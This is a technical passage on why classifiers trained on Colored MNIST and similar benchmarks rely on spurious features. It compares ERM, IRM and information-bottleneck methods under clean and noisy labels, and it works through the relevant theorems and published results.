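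There are so many nuisance features that each training example has an almost unique pattern of them. The classifier can use this pattern to give any single example any label, with hardly any effect on the others. It can therefore reach zero training error either by relying on the invariant features and memorizing the exceptions, or by relying on the spurious features and memorizing a different set of exceptions, so training error doesn't determine which solution it learns.

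The size of the weights determines which solution training favors. Among linear classifiers that fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent with the usual logistic loss tends toward the one that achieves a given margin with the smallest weights. The standard measure of their size is the norm, ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Memorizing one example adds a roughly constant amount C to the squared norm. Training therefore tends toward the solution with the smaller total squared norm, counting both the rule itself and the examples it leaves to be memorized.

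The number of exceptions is easy to work out for n training examples. The invariant rule fails on every mislabeled example, which makes nη. The spurious rule fails in two situations: when the feature disagrees with the clean label and the label was not flipped, or when it agrees and the label was flipped. That makes

$$n\,\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta\big]$$

Subtracting nη leaves n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), the number of additional examples that the spurious rule has to memorize. Theorem 4.2 of Qiao and Low compares the cost of memorizing these with the difference in cost between the rules themselves. With high probability, the classifier based on spurious features has the smaller norm if

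$$\|w^{(\text{inv})}_{\text{inv}}\|^2 - \|w^{(\text{spu})}_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n\,(1-\gamma)\,(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side is the extra squared weight needed to express the invariant rule, leaving out memorization. Qiao and Low assume that it is not negative, because invariant features are usually more complicated than spurious ones. For Colored MNIST this is plausible, since recognizing a digit takes more than telling red from green. The right side is the extra cost of memorization for the spurious rule, and each factor affects it differently:

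- n is the number of training examples. More examples mean more exceptions, which makes the spurious rule relatively expensive.
- 1 − γ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature contradicts the clean label. If there are none, the spurious rule has no extra exceptions, and the simpler rule wins.
- 1 − 2η is the effect of the noise. It is 1 with clean labels and shrinks to 0 as η approaches one half.
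- C is the cost of memorizing one example. It grows with the number and the variance of the nuisance features.

The third factor matters most here. The table shows it for n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, where the spurious feature contradicts the clean label in only ten examples.

| Label noise rate η | Exceptions to the invariant rule | Exceptions to the spurious rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
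| 0.10 | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 400 | 402 | 2 |

Label noise adds hundreds of exceptions to both rules, and most of them are the same examples. Only the ten examples whose features disagree can favor one rule over the other. With clean labels, all ten favor the invariant rule. At η = 0.25, an average of 2.5 of them have flipped labels, which match the spurious feature, while 7.5 still favor the invariant rule, so its net advantage is five examples.

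Suppose the invariant rule requires 7C more norm to express than the spurious one. With clean labels, the invariant classifier still has the smaller norm, because it memorizes ten fewer examples. At η = 0.15 it memorizes seven fewer, and the norms are equal. Above that rate the spurious classifier has the smaller norm, even though the invariant features still predict better on new data.

The theorem is narrower than this example may suggest. It compares two extremes, a classifier that ignores the spurious features and one that ignores the invariant features. Qiao and Low acknowledge that a mixture of both could have an even smaller norm. So the theorem shows that there is no reason to expect gradient descent to settle on the purely invariant classifier, but not how far it moves toward the spurious one or how much test accuracy falls as a result. The result also depends heavily on the left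 side of the inequality. If the invariant rule requires no larger a norm than the spurious rule, the spurious classifier does not have the smaller norm at any noise rate below one half. The theorem also concerns only linear models, though Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, describe a similar tendency in deep networks, where they say noisy labels strengthen spurious features in the deeper layers.

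### The simulation

Qiao and Low tested the argument on artificial data with n = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and 3,000 nuisance dimensions. The invariant and spurious features had five dimensions each and the same variance, so neither set was simpler or clearer. Each set revealed what it encoded almost without error. The model was logistic regression with a very weak penalty on large weights.

With clean labels, the model classified new examples almost perfectly, including those in which the spurious feature contradicted the label, even though it had seen only ten such examples in training. As the noise rate rose, its error on this minority increased much more than its error on the majority, and its decision boundary tilted toward the spurious feature. The results were much the same when a random projection mixed the features, so they don't depend on each feature having its own inputs.

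Qiao and Low also trained the two extreme classifiers from the theorem and compared their norms. The spurious classifier had the larger norm with clean labels but tended to have the smaller norm at higher noise rates. They conclude that penalizing large weights, a common remedy for memorization, may not help here, because the preference for small weights is what favors the spurious solution.

The flips in this simulation are independent of the spurious feature, so the population effect can't explain any of this. Qiao and Low prove the corresponding result for unlimited data: at any noise rate below one half, the best classifier for clean labels is still the best for noisy ones, and it minimizes the average loss by lowering its confidence to 1 − η. A rule based only on the spurious feature can't be more accurate than this classifier, even on the noisy labels. As with the digits colored before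 the flip, the invariant feature remains the better predictor under noise, and the noise can matter only because the training set is finite.

### What more data does

In the simulation, more training data reduced the errors on both majority and minority examples, despite the noise. The theorem suggests that this happens because the spurious rule's extra exceptions increase with the amount of data, from 5 at 1,000 examples to 50 at 10,000 when η = 0.25, while the complexity of either rule stays roughly the same. With enough data, the invariant classifier therefore becomes the simpler one, exceptions included.

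That reasoning doesn't apply to the original Colored MNIST. There the color is assigned from the final label, so a color-only classifier has np exceptions at every noise rate. Its disadvantage is n(p − η), which becomes an advantage once η exceeds p. The table gives exceptions per 1,000 training images, with p = 0.15.

| Label noise rate η | Exceptions to shape | Exceptions to color, if color copies the clean label | Exceptions to color, if color copies the flipped label |
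|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 220 | 150 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 255 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 325 | 150 |

At η = 0.25, shape leaves 75 fewer exceptions per 1,000 images than color does if color copies the clean label, and 100 more if color copies the flipped one. Both differences grow in proportion to the amount of data. More data from the same environments therefore gradually leads ERM back to shape in the first case, but favors color even more strongly in the second. Grunenwald and colleagues did not vary the size of their training sets, but their results illustrate that a large one does not protect against the population effect. With 80,000 reviews and a noise rate of 0.25, ERM was right on 6.1% of the test.

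Below the threshold, the two effects can combine. At η = 0.10, shape still has fewer exceptions than color in the original recipe, but its advantage is only 50 per 1,000 images, compared with 120 if color copied the clean label. The greater complexity of recognizing digits can more easily outweigh a small advantage. This could be why ERM fell ten points short of a shape-only network at that noise rate in the sweep by Qiao and Low. If so, a larger training set should close most of that gap but not help ERM at η = 0.25. Qiao and Low varied the amount of data only in their simulation, so this prediction is untested on Colored MNIST.

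## What the noise does for invariant risk minimization

The flipped labels that make ERM fail on Colored MNIST also make it possible for IRM to succeed. IRM drops a feature only if keeping it would violate the invariance condition, and with clean labels, keeping color would not violate it.

### The invariance condition at different noise rates

For the usual losses, Kamath and colleagues reduce the invariance condition to a requirement that, among images the representation maps to the same value, the probability of label 1 is the same in every environment.

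A green 7 has a shape that points to label 1 and a color that points to label 0. At η = 0.25, a green 7 has label 1 with probability 0.43 in the environment with p = 0.2 and 0.25 in the one with p = 0.1. No single prediction is best in both, so a representation that keeps both shape and color fails the invariance check, and IRM has to discard something. At η = 0, a green 7 always has label 1 in both environments, so the same representation passes.

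The table gives this chance at other noise rates. Its last column shows the size of the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty, in either environment, for the classifier that ERM would learn from unlimited pooled data.

| Label noise rate η | Chance of label 1 for a green 7, p = 0.2 | Chance of label 1 for a green 7, p = 0.1 | IRMv1 gradient of the ERM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.005 |
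| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.058 |

Any noise violates the exact condition. The two environments differ by 0.81 in log-odds at every noise rate above zero. But IRMv1 is much less sensitive than the exact condition. It squares the gradient, so its penalty on the ERM classifier is about 900 times smaller at η = 0.05 than at η = 0.25.

Shape and color form four combinations, which a representation can keep apart or merge. Kamath and colleagues calculated the average label in each of the 15 possible groups of these combinations. With noisy labels, only five groups have the same average in every environment. Three of those contain both labels equally often and are useless for prediction. The other two are "all high digits" and "all low digits", so the only useful invariant representation is shape. With clean labels, each of the four single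 combinations also has a constant average, so IRM can keep them all apart.

Noise has this effect only if color is based on the label after flipping. If the digits were colored before the labels were flipped, color would add no information about the label beyond what shape provides, and the full input would pass the check at any noise rate.

### When the noise rate itself varies

IRM also relies on η being the same in every environment. If η were 0.2 in one training environment and 0.3 in the other, shape would be right 80% of the time in the first and 70% in the second, so it would count as a spurious feature. A shape-only model with 75% confidence would have IRMv1 gradients of about ±0.055, not far below the ±0.087 of the color-only model in the original benchmark. If η varied while the color flip rate stayed fixed, color would have the stable relation to the label, and IRM would select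 it.

Differences in label noise between environments are less of a problem in regression than in binary classification. Under squared loss, the best prediction depends only on the average label for a given input. Noise that averages to zero doesn't change that average, even if its variance differs between environments, whereas flipping binary labels does.

Even when the true noise rate is constant, the rates in finite samples differ slightly. Kamath and colleagues imitated this with three environments whose noise rates were 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 instead of 0.25, with similar small shifts in the color flip rates. With 25,000 images per environment, a deviation of 0.005 is about two standard errors, so sampling could plausibly produce it. Enforcing the gradient condition exactly then left only the predictor that outputs zero for every image. With a moderate penalty weight λ, IRMv1 behaved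 almost as it did without the deviations, but when λ became large it collapsed abruptly to the zero predictor. λ therefore has to be large enough to outweigh color's lower risk, but not so large that sampling error rules out using shape.

### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned the difference between the clean and noisy cases into a general distinction. An invariant feature is fully informative if, once it is known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label in any environment. It is partially informative if the rest of the input still adds something in at least one environment. In symbols, with Φ* for the map that extracts the invariant feature, the two cases are

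$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e) \;\text{ for all } e \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y^e \not\perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e) \;\text{ for some } e$$

Shape is partially informative in the original Colored MNIST, because color helps to identify the flipped labels. A fully informative feature can still predict the label badly, because the model that Ahuja and colleagues use for the fully informative case allows labels to flip at any rate below one half, as long as the flips are independent of the input.

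They illustrate the fully informative case with two bits. The bit x_inv is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals it. The bit x_spu is a copy of x_inv with errors, whose rate varies between environments but stays below one half. A linear classifier predicts label 1 when

$$w_{\text{inv}}\,x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}} > \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}})$$

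Every classifier with w_inv larger than |w_spu| makes no training errors. Take w_inv = 1 and w_spu = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.75. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) score 1.5 and 1, while (0, 1) and (0, 0) score 0.5 and 0, so all four predictions are correct. If risk is the share of wrong predictions, this classifier is optimal in every environment and therefore invariant, even though a third of its weight is on the spurious bit. Infinitely many other classifiers that use the spurious bit are also invariant in this sense, and adding training environments doesn't rule out any of them.

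Despite its weight on x_spu, the example classifier is always right as long as x_spu is 0 or 1, however often the two bits disagree. But if a new environment contains the value 2, as if the color were twice as intense as before, the input (0, 2) scores 1 and the classifier gets it wrong. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear classification, ERM and IRM both succeed if the test contains only combinations of features that training also covered, and both fail if the spurious feature can take values outside its training range.

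A classifier can put unnecessary weight on a spurious feature without making errors, because its output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the model has to match the exact value of the label, so any such weight shows up as error.

### The same test with clean and noisy labels

The 2020 experiments in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* allow a direct comparison between clean and noisy versions of Colored MNIST. The clean version flips no labels and ties color to the label by selection alone, as strongly as in the original. The noisy version is the original benchmark. The table gives test accuracy averaged over ten trials. The highest accuracy a shape-based model can reach is 100% on the clean version and 75% on the noisy one.

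| Training images | Clean: ERM (%) | Clean: IRM (%) | Noisy: ERM (%) | Noisy: IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 5,000 | 76.1 | 71.2 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| 10,000 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 25.3 | 39.6 |
| 30,000 | 90.1 | 88.8 | 30.1 | 50.4 |
| 60,000 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 67.2 |

With clean labels, ERM and IRM both improve steadily with more data, and neither stays ahead. With noisy labels, more data barely helps ERM, while IRM needs at least 10,000 images to clearly outperform ERM and is still improving at 60,000.

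The paper's theory predicts this. If the chance of each label given the full input is the same in every environment, the predictor with the lowest average risk is also the one that works everywhere, so ERM and IRM have the same target. The paper also bounds how much data each method needs to get close to that target. Both bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate models and differ only by a small constant. For a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, IRM's bound is about 4% higher than ERM's, as long as the penalty term is not the larger of the two terms in IRM's bound.

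Ahuja and colleagues say that IRM fails on the clean version in this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with its 90% accuracy. Their clean version from 2021 is a better example of failure. It has ten classes, one for each digit, and each digit has its own color. In one training environment, every image has its digit's color. In the other, 90% do and the rest get a random color. All test images are randomly colored. ERM scored 60.3% and IRM 61.5%, compared with 99.0% for a network trained on images whose color carried no information.

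In principle, both methods should have succeeded here too, because the training data contain every combination of digit and color, and shape alone determines the label. But this assumes enough data and a training procedure that finds the best model. Only about 1,800 of the 40,000 training images have a color that doesn't belong to their digit, or about 20 for each of the 90 mismatched combinations. The two-class version has about 9,000 mismatches among its 60,000 images, spread over two combinations. Training also lasted only 2,000 steps, or between six and seven passes through the data, and gradient descent can be very slow to stop relying on a spurious feature, even when it would eventually. IRM has the same problems because its constraint doesn't further discourage the use of color.

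IRM can still have an advantage when the labels are clean. Suppose a model can't reliably tell from a review's text whether the review is helpful, and a word inserted into the text usually agrees with the label. The word then adds information even when every label is correct. If the word's reliability differs between environments, using it violates IRM's invariance condition, which favors dropping the word. IRM's advantage therefore depends on some uncertainty about the label that the spurious feature helps to resolve. That uncertainty can come from flipped labels, a hard task or a weak model.

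### The information-bottleneck remedy

When many classifiers are equally accurate and equally invariant, a learning method needs another criterion to select the one that ignores color. Ahuja and colleagues use the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. They measure this information by entropy. In the two-bit example with an error rate of 0.1, a representation that keeps both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, and one that keeps only x_inv has 1 bit. Both allow perfect predictions, so the bottleneck selects x_inv alone.

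Entropy is hard to minimize directly. Among continuous variables with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so limiting the variance also limits the entropy. The practical method therefore adds the variance of the representation to the IRMv1 objective, with a weight γ:

$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\text{Var}(\Phi) \Big)$$

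The full method is called IB-IRM, or IB-ERM when λ is zero. The variance term also speeds up learning in the two-bit example. In one calculation, when IB-ERM has reduced the ratio of the spurious bit's weight to the invariant bit's weight to 0.001, the ratio for ERM is still at least 0.09.

The bottleneck can't replace the invariance condition. Suppose the label depends on whether two invariant bits are equal, with some noise, while a single spurious bit copies the noisy label more reliably than the invariant bits predict it. The spurious bit is the better predictor and the simpler representation, so a bottleneck on its own would favor it. Noisy Colored MNIST involves a similar choice between complicated digits and a simple color.

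The table shows test accuracy on the two versions of Colored MNIST and two sets of photographs. Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras at different locations. The COCO task has ten kinds of object on colored backgrounds, and the test uses background colors that never appear in training. Ahuja and colleagues treat both sets of photographs as fully informative because they assume the people who labeled the pictures didn't need the background.

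| Dataset | ERM (%) | IB-ERM (%) | IRM (%) | IB-IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, clean, ten classes | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, noisy, two classes | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO with colored backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

On clean Colored MNIST, the bottleneck adds more than ten points to both methods but still leaves them 27 points below the network trained without informative colors. On the noisy version, IB-ERM scores 50.2%, which is far above ERM but no better than guessing. Its standard deviation over thirty trials was only 0.5 points, which suggests that the variance penalty had reduced variation in the output until it no longer depended on the image. IB-IRM's lead over IRM on the noisy version is well within the variation between trials.

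Combining the two penalties can also work worse than using the information bottleneck penalty alone. In an artificial version of the cow and camel problem with clean labels and three environments, ERM and IRM each misclassified more than 40% of test examples, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM misclassified almost none. With six environments, IB-ERM misclassified only 2%, but IB-IRM misclassified 43%.

The noisy results also depend on which data are used to select the penalty weights. Ahuja and colleagues used images from the test distribution, as Arjovsky and colleagues had done. When they used held-out training data instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. This is unsurprising, since a model that follows color gets 85% of such validation labels right, compared with at most 75% for a model that follows shape. On the clean version, the source of the validation data made little difference.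 *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* did get 67.2% from IRM on noisy labels with held-out training data, but it considered only penalty weights of 10,000 or more, which excluded any weight small enough for the model to rely on color.

### Zero loss means zero penalty

A network that fits every training label with high confidence has an IRMv1 penalty close to zero, whichever features it uses. The gradient in the penalty is an average over the environment's images, to which an image with score φ and label y contributes

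$$\big(\sigma(\phi) - y\big)\,\phi$$

As the score φ for a correctly fitted label grows, the error σ(φ) − y shrinks exponentially, much faster than φ grows, so their product approaches zero. For an image with label 1 and a score of 10, the product is about −0.0005. When the loss approaches zero in every environment, the penalty does too.

With clean labels, a network can reach near-zero loss by learning to read the digits, even if it relies partly on color along the way. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, no rule based on shape and color comes close to zero loss, so the IRM penalty stays active unless the network memorizes the mislabeled images. Complete memorization would reduce both the loss and the penalty to zero, but the networks Qiao and Low trained with IRM for 20,000 steps at η = 0.25 mostly did not reach it.

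They explain this by looking at how the penalty changes the training signal from a single image. For an image with label 1, the IRMv1 gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$\alpha(\phi) = 1 - 2\lambda\,\phi\,\big(1-\sigma(\phi)\big)\big(1-\phi\,\sigma(\phi)\big)$$

Under ERM, α is always 1, and each step raises the score of the recorded label. Under IRMv1 with a large λ, α becomes negative soon after the score rises above zero. Training then pushes the score back down, which makes it hard for the network to become confident about an individual label. Qiao and Low note that λ usually has to exceed 100 for good results on Colored MNIST, and that the loss of the best IRM models typically doesn't settle.

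For λ = 100, the reversal is limited to the range where α is negative, which is when the network gives the recorded label a probability between about 50% and 78%. Above that range, α is positive again and soon much larger than 1. At a score of 2, a probability of 88%, it is about 37, so the penalty pushes the network toward greater confidence. The penalty on a single image rises until the score reaches about 1.28, then falls. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can push scores past this peak.

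This explanation is incomplete because it treats one image as if it were a whole environment. The actual penalty squares the average contribution of all images in an environment, and these contributions can cancel. Suppose a network memorized half of the mislabeled images in both training environments. It would fit 87.5% of the labels in each, and a common score of about 1.95 would give a penalty of exactly zero with a lower loss than before. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out gradual memorization that proceeds at the same pace in every environment. The 20,000-step run is better evidence than the formula that IRM resists memorization.

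V-REx, which also resisted memorization in that run, has a comparable mechanism that acts on whole environments. When an environment's risk falls far enough below the average (more than 0.005 below when λ is 100), V-REx reverses the gradient for that environment. Memorizing images in one environment lowers its risk, and the reversal can then undo the memorization.

### Where IRMv1 keeps color despite the noise

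IRMv1 tests the invariance condition only in part, by checking whether multiplying all scores by a common factor would lower the risk in some environment. A model can pass this test while being too confident about some images and not confident enough about others. In 2021, Kamath and colleagues showed that models that use color can pass the test this way, but only at low noise rates.

They worked with squared loss, labels of +1 and −1, and predictors of the form w₁s + w₂c, where s is the shape and c is the color, each +1 or −1. With a = 1 − 2η and b = 1 − 2p, the gradient in an environment is zero when

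$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,ab = w_1a + w_2b$$

Subtracting the equations for two environments with different values of b leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which means that the predictor ignores color. Otherwise w₁ has to be 1/(2a), and substituting that back gives

$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

The square root is positive only if a² is greater than one half, which means a noise rate below about 0.146. The benchmark's rate is 0.25, so these additional solutions don't exist there. This explains why IRMv1 works on the standard benchmark and why it may not work on one with less noise. Kamath and colleagues credit the derivation to Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper.

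The main example has η = 0.1 and color flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 in testing. The table gives each predictor's output for a high digit and its squared loss.

| Predictor | Output, color agrees | Output, color disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
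| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 selects the predictor that uses color because it passes the gradient test and has a lower training loss than the shape-only predictor. The selected predictor depends on color even more than the one ERM learns. Adding training environments doesn't help as long as all their color flip rates are below 0.28.

Under cross-entropy, the corresponding limit is a noise rate of about 0.077. Colored MNIST with its usual training color flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 falls below this limit if η is reduced to 0.05. The IRMv1 solution then has a score of 4.98 when shape and color agree and 0.90 when they disagree. The ERM classifier's scores are 4.68 and 1.21, which is close to a solution with zero penalty, so its gradient at η = 0.05 in the first table was small.

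Accuracy would not reveal the problem. All these classifiers follow shape whenever shape and color disagree, so if they read digits perfectly, they would all score 95% in the usual test. Their average cross-entropy in that test would be 0.20 for the classifier that uses shape alone, 0.44 for ERM and 0.52 for IRMv1.

With real networks, the failure was milder than the calculation suggests. Kamath and colleagues trained each method 100 times with random settings and squared loss. On the original benchmark, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. At η = 0.1, with color flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25, the two did about equally well. IRMv1 did worse than ERM most visibly when the network processed digit and color separately and the roles were swapped, making color the invariant feature and the digit the spurious one.

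## What clean-label tests measure instead

With clean labels, shape alone determines the label, so the classifier with the lowest possible risk on the training distribution ignores color.

Trained networks often use color anyway. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that this can't be explained in the usual way, by saying that ERM uses a spurious feature because it adds information. Color adds none if the invariant feature already predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, make the same argument and add that the best predictor for the training data is then also the best for the test data. The optimum of the training objective therefore doesn't explain why a trained model still uses color. The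 training set may be too small to exclude rules that use color, the model may favor one of those rules, or the optimizer may stop before it reaches the best rule.

The table compares the original benchmark with a widely used clean version that has ten colors, one for each digit.

| | Original, η = 0.25 | Ten colors, clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy from shape alone | 75% | 100% |
| Training accuracy from color alone | 85% | up to 99.5% |
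| Accuracy lost by ignoring color | 10 points | none |
| Best classifier for the training distribution | follows color | follows shape |

Clean-label tests measure whether a method learns shape when color is easier to learn. Relying on shape doesn't lower training accuracy in these tests, whereas the noisy test measures whether a method will accept lower training accuracy to use a relation that is stable across environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) write in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that ERM will focus on color in the original benchmark "even with access to infinite data". With clean labels, infinite data would be enough to make shape the better choice.

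Strictly, as Puli and colleagues note, the argument requires only a fully informative invariant feature. Clean labels are the simplest way to guarantee one.

### Ten colors and two kinds of bird

An early ten-color dataset, in *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), gives each digit its own average color and varies the shade from image to image. If the shades vary little, color and shape both identify the digit, and the training labels don't show which one the model should use.

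*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) resolved this by adding exceptions. Between 95% and 99.5% of its 60,000 training images have the color paired with their digit, and the rest have one of the other nine colors. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) notes that reading the digit is then the only rule that classifies both kinds of image correctly.

At 99.5% agreement, only about 300 images contradict the color rule. There are 90 ways to combine a digit with a wrong color, so each combination occurs about three times. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) reports even fewer exceptions in a later version, 249 among 55,000 images.

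The next table shows how ERM did with different numbers of exceptions. Nam and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers for 100 epochs. The test set for the third column contains every combination of digit and color equally often.

| Images with their digit's color | Exceptions in training (approx.) | Test accuracy, all combinations (%) | Test accuracy, wrong color only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
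| 95% | 3,000 | 77.6 | 75.2 |
| 98% | 1,200 | 62.3 | 58.1 |
| 99% | 600 | 50.3 | 44.8 |
| 99.5% | 300 | 35.3 | 28.2 |

A tenth of the images used for the third column have the right color, and the network classifies nearly all of those correctly. The last column therefore better measures whether the network can read digits without help from color.

The training loss does little to reward reading digits here. Guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.30. At 99.5% agreement between color and label, a model that uses only color can reduce this to about 0.04, which is 98% of the possible improvement. The model could remove the remainder either by learning to read digits or by memorizing 300 images.

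The losses during training are consistent with this. Nam and colleagues found that the loss on images with the usual color quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and started to fall only after the loss on the usual-color images was near zero.

The other common clean design, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, but the bird determines the label. According to Creager and colleagues, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

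Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy for this dataset, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies worst. Creager and colleagues reported that ERM classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on the test set, but got only 60.3% in the worst group. That average must give more weight to the common combinations, because an equally weighted average of the four groups could be no higher than about 90% with one group at 60.3%.

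Clean labels should also make it easier to choose between trained models. On held-out data from the training distribution, a model that recognizes birds or digits perfectly scores higher than one that relies on the background or color, whereas on the original Colored MNIST the color model scores higher. Puli and colleagues compared choosing ERM's settings by worst-group validation accuracy with choosing them by validation accuracy averaged over the classes, which requires no group labels. Switching to the class average lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds only from 70.8% to 69.1%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where gender is the spurious feature and the task is to recognize blond hair, it lowered that accuracy from 72.8% to 57.5%. A perfect model would score highest under either method, but average accuracy may not distinguish well between imperfect ones.

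### Two kinds of skew

To find out why ERM fails on clean data, Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks that should be as easy as possible. In these tasks, the invariant features predict the label perfectly, and their distribution never changes. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, is a separate input, and is unrelated to the invariant features among examples with the same label.

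In the simplest clean-label task, the invariant feature is a single number equal to the label, +1 or −1, and the spurious feature usually agrees with the label. The linear classifier that separates the classes with the widest margin ignores the spurious feature, however strongly it correlates with the label. Something in more realistic data must therefore cause classifiers to rely on the spurious feature.

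Nagarajan and colleagues reproduced it with handwritten digits. They passed each image through a layer of random weights, which made high and low digits linearly separable, and added one input that stood in for color. At test time, this input always contradicted the label. The more often it had agreed with the label in training, the worse the maximum-margin classifier did.

They attribute this to what they call a geometric skew. A classifier that uses only the digits needs a larger weight norm to separate many images than a few, perhaps because a larger set contains more unusual digits. If the classifier uses color for most images, it only has to separate the few exceptions by their digits, which requires only a small weight norm. A classifier that combines color and digits this way can have a smaller norm than one that uses only the digits.

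Their theorem limits the weight on the spurious feature, w_sp, when that feature is +1 or −1:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1$$

Here w_all is the smallest set of weights that separates all the images by digit, and w_min is the smallest that separates the exceptions. If the exceptions need only 4% of the norm, w_sp is at least 0.6, and reversing the color moves a score by at least 1.2. This is enough to misclassify an image that was on the right side by a margin of 1. If the exceptions need 80% of the norm, w_sp is at most 0.25.

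The other cause is a statistical skew, which arises because gradient descent stops after a finite time. It affects even the simplest task, where the widest-margin classifier would ignore color. Let q be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, the gradient for the spurious weight reaches zero at

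$$w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For q = 0.9 this is about 1.10. The invariant weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time t. The spurious weight is about 17% of the invariant weight at t = 1,000 and still about 8% at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this slow decline in the ratio occurs in all their easy tasks without a geometric skew, and that a stronger correlation makes it slower.

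They also isolated the effect of statistical skew on neural networks. They made two versions of each image, one where the spurious feature agreed with the label and one where it didn't, and duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact copies don't change the geometry of the data, so this introduced no geometric skew. Networks trained with the duplicates still relied more on the spurious feature, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

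Without either skew, linear models don't fail on these easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues expect further causes in deep networks and harder tasks.

### Simple features

One likely cause is that networks favor simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In one of their artificial datasets, a single threshold on the first input separates the classes. Each of the other 49 inputs also separates them, but only with several thresholds, because the classes alternate along it in five bands. The trained networks relied only on the first input.

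They also built a dataset of 50,000 images, each with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Swapping in random digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while swapping the photographs made no difference. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined this kind of bias rigorously and proved it for networks with one hidden layer.

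In these two datasets, both features predict the label without exception, so even unlimited data wouldn't favor one over the other. The datasets measure only which feature a network tends to use, and using the digits is not a mistake by the standard of the training data.

A variant of the artificial dataset is closer to the ten-color design. For 10% of examples, the simple input is unrelated to the label, so a rule based on it can be at most 95% accurate, while one based on the complicated inputs can still reach 100%. Shah and colleagues found that networks nevertheless used only the simple input, so the preference for simplicity lowered their accuracy even on data like the training data.

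Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because ERM fails even in the tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, where the invariant rule is simple and linear. Puli and colleagues object that a bias toward simple features describes the start of training but doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later.

### Large margins

Puli and colleagues instead blame a preference for large margins. An example's margin is the model's score for it multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The preference arises because gradient descent tends toward small weights, here the smallest that give every example a margin of at least 1.

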